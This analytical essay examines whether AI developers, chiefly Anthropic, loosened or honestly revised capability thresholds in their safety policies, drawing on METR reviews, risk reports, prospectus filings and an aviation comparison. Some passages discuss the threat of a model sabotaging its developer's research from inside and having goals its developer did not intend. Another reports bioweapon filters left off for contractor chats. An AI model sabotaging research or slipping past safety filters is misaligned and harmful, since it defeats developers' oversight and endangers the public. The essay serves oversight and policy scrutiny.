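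A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which model is stronger. Once a model has passed every test meant to rule out a danger, the developer can write harder tests, but that takes time, and the next model may pass those too. Otherwise the developer has to rely on trends, staff surveys and expert judgement.

In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's capabilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. It judged instead that the model appeared to continue an existing trend, and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic supported this judgment. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects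 lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1, released in September, mainly from information Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten working days. METR drafted the summary of its findings and approved the final text, but Anthropic could review and edit it in between. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

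Judging a model against a trend has its own weakness, because every model in a series can be on trend while the trend gets steeper. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's tests, Anthropic judged that the model's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends". That is reassuring about a sudden jump, but Anthropic's threshold is partly about how fast the trend itself is rising. NASA's reviewers made a similar comparison when they judged new O-ring damage by the damage on earlier flights.

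Surveys of staff are also hard to interpret. The LessWrong user wunan started a discussion of a system card in which heavy users of a model estimated how much it had increased their output. The median answer was that their output had doubled, and the average was that it had more than tripled. A sceptical commenter cited METR's finding that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work.

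### How the definition of the AI research threshold changed

The table compares Anthropic's wording across four versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic summarises the first three on its policy updates page, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the fourth.

| Version | What meets the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two separate thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research, and causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling | An entry-level researcher's work; the existing rate of scaling |
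| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, with "progress" defined as progress in overall AI capabilities | No change announced |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | For the pace: what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help |

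By July, Anthropic had removed the threshold for entry-level research. This raised the bar considerably, because a model could do all the work of a junior researcher without replacing every scientist at the company or doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic kept studying the danger that the old threshold was meant to catch, a model capable enough to sabotage the company's research. The August 2026 Risk Report opens with a long section on it.

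In April, Anthropic clarified that AI "doubling the rate of progress" referred to the capabilities of AI models, after readers pointed out that it could also refer to the productivity of the people who build them. An estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows that the two readings differ greatly. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

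In Cotra's model, capabilities depend on the computing power used in training and on how efficiently developers' methods use it. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' productivity has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra estimates that researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive, and perhaps ten times by late 2026, because faster research uses up easy ideas sooner.

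On the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up progress by only 21% to 28%. A company could therefore pass the threshold on the productivity reading long before passing it on the capabilities reading. METR has argued that AI plausibly more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, so the choice of reading had practical consequences. Anthropic's choice was still consistent with its earlier policy, because the 2025 wording already referred to the rate of scaling, which is closer to capabilities than to productivity.

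The baseline in the July version is probably harder to exceed than the one from February. Suppose models gained 10 points a year on some benchmark from 2018 to 2024, and then 14 points a year because of better training methods that owed little to AI. Doubling the pace would take 20 points a year against the February baseline but 28 against the July one. The change makes sense, because a threshold for AI-driven progress shouldn't count gains that people made without AI. But it also lets a developer raise the threshold when its human researchers have a very good year.

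The July version also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, which makes the threshold harder to meet. But it need only be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for proof of the cause. The doubling itself need not have happened yet, because the threshold covers one that the company will "observe or expect".

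### Opus 4.6 and the February report

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the entry-level threshold, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to set out the most immediate risks from a model with goals its developer did not intend, and explain how it had reduced them.

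Anthropic published a report on much the same subject anyway. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a "sabotage risk report" for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, because it did not want to rely only on subjective verdicts. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report. Publishing the report was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, since less depended on whether the verdict was right.

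Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks after the verdict, and Anthropic's first Risk Report dates from the same month. In the report, the company argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed that part of the report with access to some unpublished material and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

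Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which made the model look safer. The error was minor and isn't evidence of bad faith, but a single answer can affect the results of a small survey.

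METR also objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. This proved the more important objection, because Anthropic later met its threshold through acceleration, when no model seemed close to replacing its researchers.

METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of what had emerged since Opus 4.6's release. METR's own tests suggested that the model could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it automating one. Anthropic planned to revise the report, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support inadequate. Anthropic seems to have reached the right answer with a weak argument, which did little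 harm while models were well short of the threshold but would be much less useful for a model close to it.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report, published on 14 August, covered the period up to 15 July. It applied the new definition, which had taken effect only a week before that period ended. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz found the new AI research threshold harder to understand but fine.

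Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company did so with less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests. The remaining measures conflicted. Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Yet on AECI, Anthropic's index combining many benchmarks, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understated Model 2's abilities because Anthropic had built the model for internal research, not general use.

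Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report.

Anthropic accurately stated that the acceleration was less than a factor of 2, but left out the most useful fact, which was that its estimate was only 1.5% below that threshold. The same statement would have been true of an acceleration of 1.2, to which a reader would respond very differently. No one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 1.5%, and METR thought that the public report understated the acceleration.

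METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. However, Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low.

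These views are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning, which can be correct while the danger is still small. A dispute about whether the pace was just under or just over double therefore has little bearing on how dangerous the models were in July, but it is relevant to whether Anthropic would recognise the warning in time to act.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Alongside the review, METR published a longer investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR sent the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The staff held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

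METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The table lists this estimate with others from the same months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the two estimates that come from system cards.

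| Source | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report, public version | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for a later Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's estimate from AECI scores, November | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

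The estimates come from different data and methods, so small differences between them may mean nothing. But the estimates published after August rose as new models appeared, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a developer kept lowering its estimates to stay under a threshold.

The central figure of 1.9 depends on how METR did the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who leaves out unreleased models could see a single jump when the Mythos models arrived and no lasting change of pace.

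The cause is even less certain than the size. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, or about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. By itself, that would raise the pace to 1.72 times the old one, which would count as "a substantial part" under Anthropic's definition. But METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) noted that METR cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Similarly, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed that AI was a key reason the faster pace had continued.

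Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how Anthropic sped up its research could speed up other developers' research and add to the danger the threshold is meant to flag.

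METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, including forecasts for future models. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The full evidence might therefore not settle the matter. Because of the redactions, readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust, when they might otherwise have formed their own.

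The terms varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review of a different part of the August report, was based only on Anthropic's internal copy of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted anything, but it redacted nothing. The review that drew on the most evidence, with far more access, was published without most of its best material.

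Cotra compared the public report with the July definition and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra had not worked on the METR investigation or seen the unredacted version of the report. The researchers who leaned the other way were judging Anthropic's position in mid-July, while Cotra was writing on 6 November, so the two views don't contradict each other.

### Three filings in fifteen days

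Anthropic changed its verdict in documents written for investors. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the United States requires companies doing so to file a prospectus that describes their main risks. Zinner compared the versions of these documents.

In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. METR published its findings three days later. In a second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

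Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR's tests were broadly consistent with that judgment. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the previous generation at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

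Both verdicts can be right because one is about a model and the other is about a company. A dozen models may together double the pace of Anthropic's work even if each falls well short of replacing its researchers. Checking models one at a time is therefore a poor way to detect acceleration. A faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that caused it is finished, so a developer that wants advance warning has to rely on forecasts.

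Forecasts have drawbacks too. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the expectation was cautious or bold, or what result would prove it wrong.

Little changed immediately. Anthropic wrote that it was evaluating the implications and would publish further reports. Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Under the policy, the company planned to respond to the threshold by thoroughly testing its models' goals, along with its existing plans for security research and record-keeping. Anthropic had already finished one planned measure in October, a better way of finding holes in its biological weapons filters.

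Meeting the threshold did not by itself require Anthropic to stop anything. Since version 3.0, its duty to delay a model has depended on what competitors are doing, and Anthropic had not named any model as having crossed the threshold. When it paused general releases of new advanced models at the end of November, Amodei presented the company's recent steps as voluntary.

### Did Anthropic move the threshold or meet it?

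Anthropic's successive changes can look like drift. It found the entry-level threshold hard to rule out and removed it from its policy within five months. It chose the reading of "progress" that is harder to reach and a baseline that is harder to double. In August it reported an acceleration "less than a factor of 2" when its own figures implied 1.97.

Anthropic also decided its close calls the same way until November. Suppose its verdicts on Opus 4.6, on the pace of progress in August and on Mythos 5.2 each had a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, there would be a 66% chance that at least one was wrong, even if the company judged every case honestly. The real figure is probably lower, because the verdicts relied on much of the same evidence.

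But Anthropic did not act in November like a developer determined to stay below its threshold. METR's estimates ranged from 1.3 to 3, so the company could have argued for months that a doubling had not been established. It had also just judged that its newest model did not qualify. Instead it declared the threshold met before it judged that any single model had met it, using the part of its definition that let it act on an expectation. It had given METR extensive access to its internal data, and it told investors that it had previously failed to notice an acceleration.

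Other motives could explain the decision. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so Anthropic had a legal reason to be candid, apart from its safety policy. METR had just published an estimate of about 2, which would have made a denial awkward. And a company selling shares may not mind telling investors that its AI is speeding up its research.

The declaration also committed Anthropic to much less than it would have a year before, because version 3.0 had since removed both the requirement to protect such models from theft by states and the unconditional promise to pause. A developer can more easily admit to reaching a threshold when little follows from it automatically. The record on this threshold therefore only weakly supports the idea that Anthropic pushed its estimates down. Most of the loosening was in the threshold's definition and, above all, in the action it required.

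Mowshowitz expects developers to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, and accepts that a developer should be able to loosen a rule when it has good evidence. But Mowshowitz argues that the bar should be much higher when a model is about to test the rule, because that is when people are most likely to rationalise. A developer should therefore sometimes honour a threshold it has come to think is mistaken, and accept the drawbacks.

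### Biological weapons

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The higher one, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

Anthropic applied precautionary safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it was sure the model had reached the lower threshold. By September 2026, it considered the question settled for its best models and judged that Mythos 5.1 had CB-1 capabilities. This doesn't prove that Opus 4 was dangerous, but the safeguards were in use well before Anthropic had a model that clearly needed them.

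Anthropic revised the definition of the higher threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern". A model now reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace rare experts, because Anthropic believes that a shortage of such people limits the development of new weapons. If that belief is correct, the new definition targets the danger more precisely. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. For example, a model might help ordinary scientists run so many more experiments that they succeed without anyone of exceptional talent. Such a model could be dangerous and still fall short of the revised threshold.

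In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the same model, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. A model just below the threshold would therefore have had the same protection as one far below it.

The largest correction came from a discovery about the safeguards rather than the models. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to check conversations and block help with biological weapons. Drawing on the August Risk Report, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

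A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached anyone who might have noticed. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers covered by CB-1. It also acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of them.

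Anthropic then had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written and flag harmful biological content. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, which used the same systems, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to provoke dangerous answers, which left 62. These are small numbers for so much traffic, although the model could have missed some harmful content.

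The gap existed when Anthropic assessed its risks in February 2026, but the company had not noticed it. In August it gave its February position on known weapons a worse rating, though still no worse than "low". The models and the threshold were the same, but Anthropic no longer believed that its safeguards covered everyone, an assumption it had relied on without checking thoroughly enough. A company looking for ways to lower its estimates would have had little reason to reopen an old assessment. The episode also suggests that a developer can estimate a model's abilities carefully and still be badly wrong about the risk.

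In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold either. The public gets the model as Fable 5.2, with biological safeguards, while organisations in fields such as biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the verdict on biology but doubted that Anthropic's tests would detect a sudden leap in ability before it happened. A safety margin is the usual protection against such a leap, but Anthropic has not had a fixed one since it dropped its sixfold buffer in 2024.

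## How can drift be told apart from learning?

Developers wrote their first thresholds before anyone had tested a dangerous model, so some were guesses. In 2023, for example, Anthropic required stronger safeguards for models that could survive and copy themselves without human help. The changelog to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes this requirement as "an attempt to establish some threshold" while the company developed a better sense of the threats.

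A developer that keeps a badly chosen threshold may pay for safeguards against a harmless ability, and its testers may spend weeks on that ability when they could be studying a more dangerous one. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2024 when it stopped fixing its tests in advance. It wrote that such tests could both miss new risks and be too cautious.

Mowshowitz points out that if developers can never loosen their rules, the rules can never be strict. A developer that can't correct a cautious guess later has more reason to start with a lenient one. Because a looser threshold may be such a correction, outsiders can't identify drift from the loosening alone.

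### Predictable revisions

Statistics offers one test for bias. Suppose a developer repeatedly estimates how much one finished model would help a novice make a pathogen. If the estimates are unbiased, nobody at the company should be able to predict whether the next one will be higher or lower on average. Staff who expect next month's estimate to be ten points lower already have a reason to lower today's. In other words:

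today's estimate = the average of the possible next estimates, weighted by their probability

A long run of revisions in one direction suggests bias. If each revision is equally likely to raise or lower the estimated risk, the chance that six in a row lower it is (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

That figure can mislead someone who looks for suspicious runs after the fact. If developers revise 20 separate estimates six times each, there is a 27% chance that at least one estimate falls in all six of its revisions.

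Unbiased revisions also don't have to be equally likely to go up or down. Suppose testers think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous ability, and each test would reveal it 30% of the time if it existed. One clean test lowers the estimate to 7.2%, and six lower it to 1.3%. There is a 91% chance that all six tests come back clean, so an unbiased team will usually lower its estimate six times in a row. The rare jump to 100%, when a test finds the ability, balances the many small falls. Detecting bias therefore requires considering the size of the revisions as well as their direction.

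The test works only if the quantity being estimated stays the same. Estimates for a series of models should usually rise, because the models keep improving. Estimates of how fast Anthropic was progressing rose between August and November 2026, but Anthropic may also have been progressing faster.

The test doesn't apply directly to policy commitments either, because a commitment is a decision rather than an estimate. A developer that starts out strict because it knows little can expect to loosen its rules as it learns more. Suppose it releases a model only if the top of its estimated risk range is below 100. If better tests narrow the range from ±30% to ±10% of the central estimate, the highest central estimate that can pass rises from about 77 to about 91. The developer could have predicted that change without being biased.

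For the same reason, one can't treat the 306 changes that Zhu traced, 230 of which were weakenings, as coin tosses. Each developer also made many of those changes together in a single rewrite.

Developers have published few repeated estimates of a fixed risk. In one example, from August 2026, Anthropic gave its February position on known biological weapons a worse rating. That revision raised the estimated risk, but a single revision is almost no evidence about bias.

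### Five questions about a change

Since the statistical test rarely applies, outsiders need more practical ways to judge a revision. Five questions are useful:

- Did the developer make the change before or after it knew the result?
- What new evidence supports the change?
- Would equally strong evidence in the other direction have tightened the threshold?
- Has the developer reported the total change since the first version?
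- Did someone without a stake in the outcome agree?

Timing matters because a developer that changes a threshold before testing a model doesn't yet know which threshold would suit it. But people often discover what is wrong with a rule when they first have to apply it, so a late change can be an honest correction. An early change can also be unjustified, and critics objected when Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause, even though no model had yet forced the choice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited the company with honesty and considered openly breaking the promise better than silently changing the policy just before a release.

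New evidence could be a laboratory trial, an incident or a measured failure rate. Developers often offer a new argument instead. The argument may be sound, but if they could have made it when they wrote the original rule, one should ask why they made it only later.

Asking how a developer would have responded to the opposite result helps detect one-sided scrutiny. A developer that would raise its threshold after novices failed in the laboratory should also be willing to lower it after they succeeded. Outsiders can rarely observe what a developer would have done, but they can check whether it has ever tightened a rule on similar evidence.

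To find the total change, readers need a comparison with the first version as well as the previous one. METR (2026) did something similar on a small scale when it updated its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, publishing both versions of the review with an appendix on the differences. Such a comparison matters much more for a framework with nine versions, because few readers will put it together themselves.

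Outside agreement is valuable only if the reviewer considers the right question. Anthropic commissions an outside compliance review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could find that Anthropic had amended a threshold by the correct procedure without judging whether it should have amended it.

### Twin-engine flights over water

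In aviation, a regulator relaxed a safety limit several times for good reasons. The law article *ETOPS Exception to the 60-Minute Rule* (2013) explains that US rules barred commercial aircraft with fewer than three engines from flying more than 60 minutes from a suitable airport. A twin-engine aircraft that lost one engine over an ocean would have to reach land on the other. ETOPS, now short for "extended operations", is the system of exceptions to this rule.

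The successive limits and their conditions appear in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), a rule from the US aviation regulator.

| Maximum flying time from an airport | First allowed | Engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Experience the airline needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes | 1977, in the Caribbean | No figure given | No minimum |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | About 0.05 | 12 months with the same aircraft and engines |
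| 180 minutes | 1988 | 0.02 | 12 months of flights under the 120-minute limit |
| 207 minutes | 2000, in the North Pacific only | 0.02 | Current approval for 180 minutes |

*Conditions under the FAA's 1988 guidance and its later additions. The FAA could accept less experience, or equivalent experience, after a review.*

In 2007 the FAA set rules for flights beyond 180 minutes. Most of these flights require engines with no more than 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, according to the copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

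The longer limits came with stricter engine requirements. Suppose one engine has failed and the other fails at the maximum permitted rate. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of losing the second engine during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. At 0.02, the chance during a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 16,700. The risk during the longest permitted diversion therefore fell, even though the limit rose by half. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent and that the remaining engine is no more likely to fail when it works alone.

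The FAA could check engine reliability because shutdowns are common enough to count. Its *Appendix K* requires at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before an ordinary approval, though the agency can reduce this if other experience makes up for it. Over 250,000 hours, a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours means 12 or 13 shutdowns, and a rate of 0.02 means five. NASA also relaxed its standard for the O-rings after successful flights, but it kept accepting damage it couldn't explain, whereas the FAA required manufacturers to find and correct the causes of shutdowns.

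ETOPS does well on most of the five questions. The required rates were in place before an airline applied, and the evidence came from engines in service. If a type of engine became less reliable, the FAA could withdraw its approval. The FAA described the whole series of changes from the original 60-minute limit in its 2007 rule. A working group of more than 50 representatives drafted the proposal. Many came from airlines and manufacturers, but others represented pilots' unions and the families of accident victims.

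The FAA openly acknowledged that airlines had pressed for longer limits, so commercial pressure alone doesn't prove drift. The extension from 180 to 207 minutes was harder to justify on reliability grounds. The industry requested it, and the shutdown rate stayed the same, so the chance of losing the second engine rose from about 1 in 16,700 to 1 in 14,500. The FAA limited the extra time to North Pacific flights when weather or airport conditions ruled out the normal 180-minute limit. Repeated 15% extensions like this one, without better engines, would have been drift.

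The revisions also revealed a danger the old rule had missed. That rule focused mainly on two-engine aircraft, but any aircraft may have to divert because of a fire, a medical emergency or a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing found that 33 of 73 cases of lost cabin pressure at cruising altitude between 1980 and 2000 involved aircraft with more than two engines. In 2007 the FAA extended many of the requirements to passenger aircraft with three or four engines on the most remote routes.

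AI developers would have difficulty copying this approach. They don't have a common, countable failure that is as closely linked to catastrophe as an engine shutdown is to a crash, and each new model may fail in new ways. The FAA faced a similar problem with the Boeing 777, which had no service record. It let Boeing rely on demanding ground and flight tests instead, but Boeing also had to show that it had removed the flaws of earlier designs. That required a long record of how earlier aircraft had failed.

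### Three documented changes

The table applies the five questions to three changes developers made to their frameworks. "None cited" means the developer mentioned none in its own account of the change.

| | Anthropic's insider footnote, May 2025 | Google DeepMind's removal of "2x", September 2025 | Anthropic's AI research threshold, April and July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the result was known? | No, the standard was about to apply | Unclear | Unclear |
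| New evidence | None cited, only an argument about likely attackers | None cited | None cited, only problems found in discussion |
| Would opposite evidence have tightened it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but Anthropic later declared the threshold met |
| Total change reported? | No, only the latest edit | No | No, but the changelog has an entry for each version |
| Outside agreement | None cited | None cited | None cited for the definition, though METR reviewed the estimate |

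#### The insider footnote

The footnote that excluded most insiders with access to Anthropic's models looks most like drift because of its timing. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that when Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7, it already expected that it might need the stricter standard for its next model. The company revised the policy on 31 March 2025 without making this change, then narrowed the protection six weeks later, days before the standard first applied.

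Anthropic's reasons didn't depend on anything it had learned in those six weeks. Besides its argument about biological weapons, it wrote that the main danger from AI that automates research was the AI sabotaging the company from inside, rather than someone stealing the model. Both arguments may be correct, in which case removing the requirement was an improvement. But the company could have made both arguments before the requirement became urgent.

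The matter would be easier to settle if the changelog showed whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement on the day it released Claude Opus 4 and how many employees the new exception covered.

#### The removed "2x"

Google DeepMind dropped its example of a doubling in the pace of AI progress after less than eight months. Its *Frontier Safety* page dates the version with the example to 4 February 2025 and the version without it to 22 September.

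Whether removing the number weakened the commitment is debatable, because the number was only an example and Zhu normally disregards changes to examples. Zhu still coded the edit as a weakening, reasoning that the threshold had lost its numerical reference point. The other edits to the same sentence make that judgement easier to defend.

DeepMind may have learned that nobody could measure a doubling reliably, but then it would probably have proposed something easier to measure. It removed the number without replacing it, which also makes later drift harder to detect.

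#### The AI research threshold

Anthropic's changes to its AI research threshold are the hardest of the three to judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace the company would expect without significant help from AI. In April 2026, the company announced that it was clarifying the threshold without significantly changing the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes".

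The April version also ruled out interpreting the threshold in terms of productivity. According to BestHub's *Anthropic Warns*, a survey of 130 Anthropic researchers the month before had found a median productivity increase of about fourfold with Claude Mythos Preview. Under the productivity interpretation, the company might already have crossed the threshold, which makes the timing of the change awkward. However, the 2025 wording also pointed to capabilities rather than productivity.

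In July, Anthropic added a second baseline, its fastest pace of progress without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed from 10 points a year to 5, but AI keeps it at 10. That is double the pace without AI, which could have met the April definition. Under the July definition, the pace would have to reach 20 points a year.

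Anthropic explained that the threshold should detect AI progress that speeds up further progress, and that a steady pace might stay steady. This is a good reason for the second baseline, but it came from discussion rather than new measurements. Anthropic also began to require that further acceleration seem likely, whereas the April wording had required only that it be possible.

Whether the July wording delayed the crossing depends on what caused the earlier acceleration. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated in November, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old one. The actual pace would have been only 1.6 times the pace without AI. Anthropic would not have met the April definition either, so the second baseline would have made no difference. But if Anthropic was right that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, that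 faster pace could eventually become the second baseline, and doubling it would be much harder.

Anthropic declared the threshold met in November despite the July wording, though it might have crossed an earlier version sooner. Outsiders know when each version took effect, but not when Anthropic drafted it or what its staff had measured by then. Dated drafts and test records could show whether Anthropic drafted the July wording before or after the measurements that put the acceleration at 1.97.

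## What could stop a threshold from drifting?

Small revisions carry a developer past a threshold only if someone wants each one, someone approves it, and nobody adds them up. Researchers, regulators and developers have proposed ways to prevent each of these conditions. Most of the evidence on whether these work comes from other fields, because few have a track record in AI.

### Loosening the hold of an earlier decision

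Psychologists have also looked for ways to reduce escalation of commitment. In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) had business students choose a product to support, told them it was doing badly, and let them decide how much more to invest. Some students had to set a minimum target in advance and reconsider if the product missed it. Others heard that the researchers would judge how they made the decision, not how it turned out. For a third group, the researchers made failure less threatening. All three techniques reduced investment in the failing product.

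A capability threshold is also a limit set in advance, so the result is mildly encouraging for safety frameworks. But the students had no procedure for changing their target after the results were in, and developers do. Developers may find it easier to copy the practice of judging people on their process. If a developer rewards its testers for careful work whether or not a model ships on time, the testers have less to gain from interpreting the results generously. This is a small change, but it doesn't affect the incentives of executives whose company profits from the release.

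*Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (Heath, 1995) found that people often set a mental budget for a project and stop when they reach it. They are more likely to keep spending if they have no budget or can't easily track what they have spent. A developer could set a similar budget for loosening a threshold, such as 20% in total since the first version. If each revision loosened the threshold by 5%, three revisions would loosen it by 16% in total, and a fourth would exceed the budget by bringing the total to 22%. Loosening is much harder to track than money, so the budget would probably fail unless someone kept a running total.

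Budgets can also stop people too early. Heath found that people sometimes refuse to spend more on a project even when finishing it would be profitable. A developer that had used up its allowance for changes might likewise keep a threshold that new evidence had shown to be wrong.

Replacing the decision maker removes the need to justify an old choice. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, studied 132 California banks over nine years. Turnover among senior managers predicted that a bank would set aside more money for bad loans and write more of them off. Bad loans did not consistently predict turnover, so the banks were probably not just firing managers whose loans had failed. But the new managers may also have had another motive, because a manager who writes off bad loans early can blame a predecessor and look better in later years.

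An AI developer could leave decisions on borderline results to people who neither approved the model's training nor wrote the threshold. They would know less about the model, and they would still work for a company that gains from releasing it.

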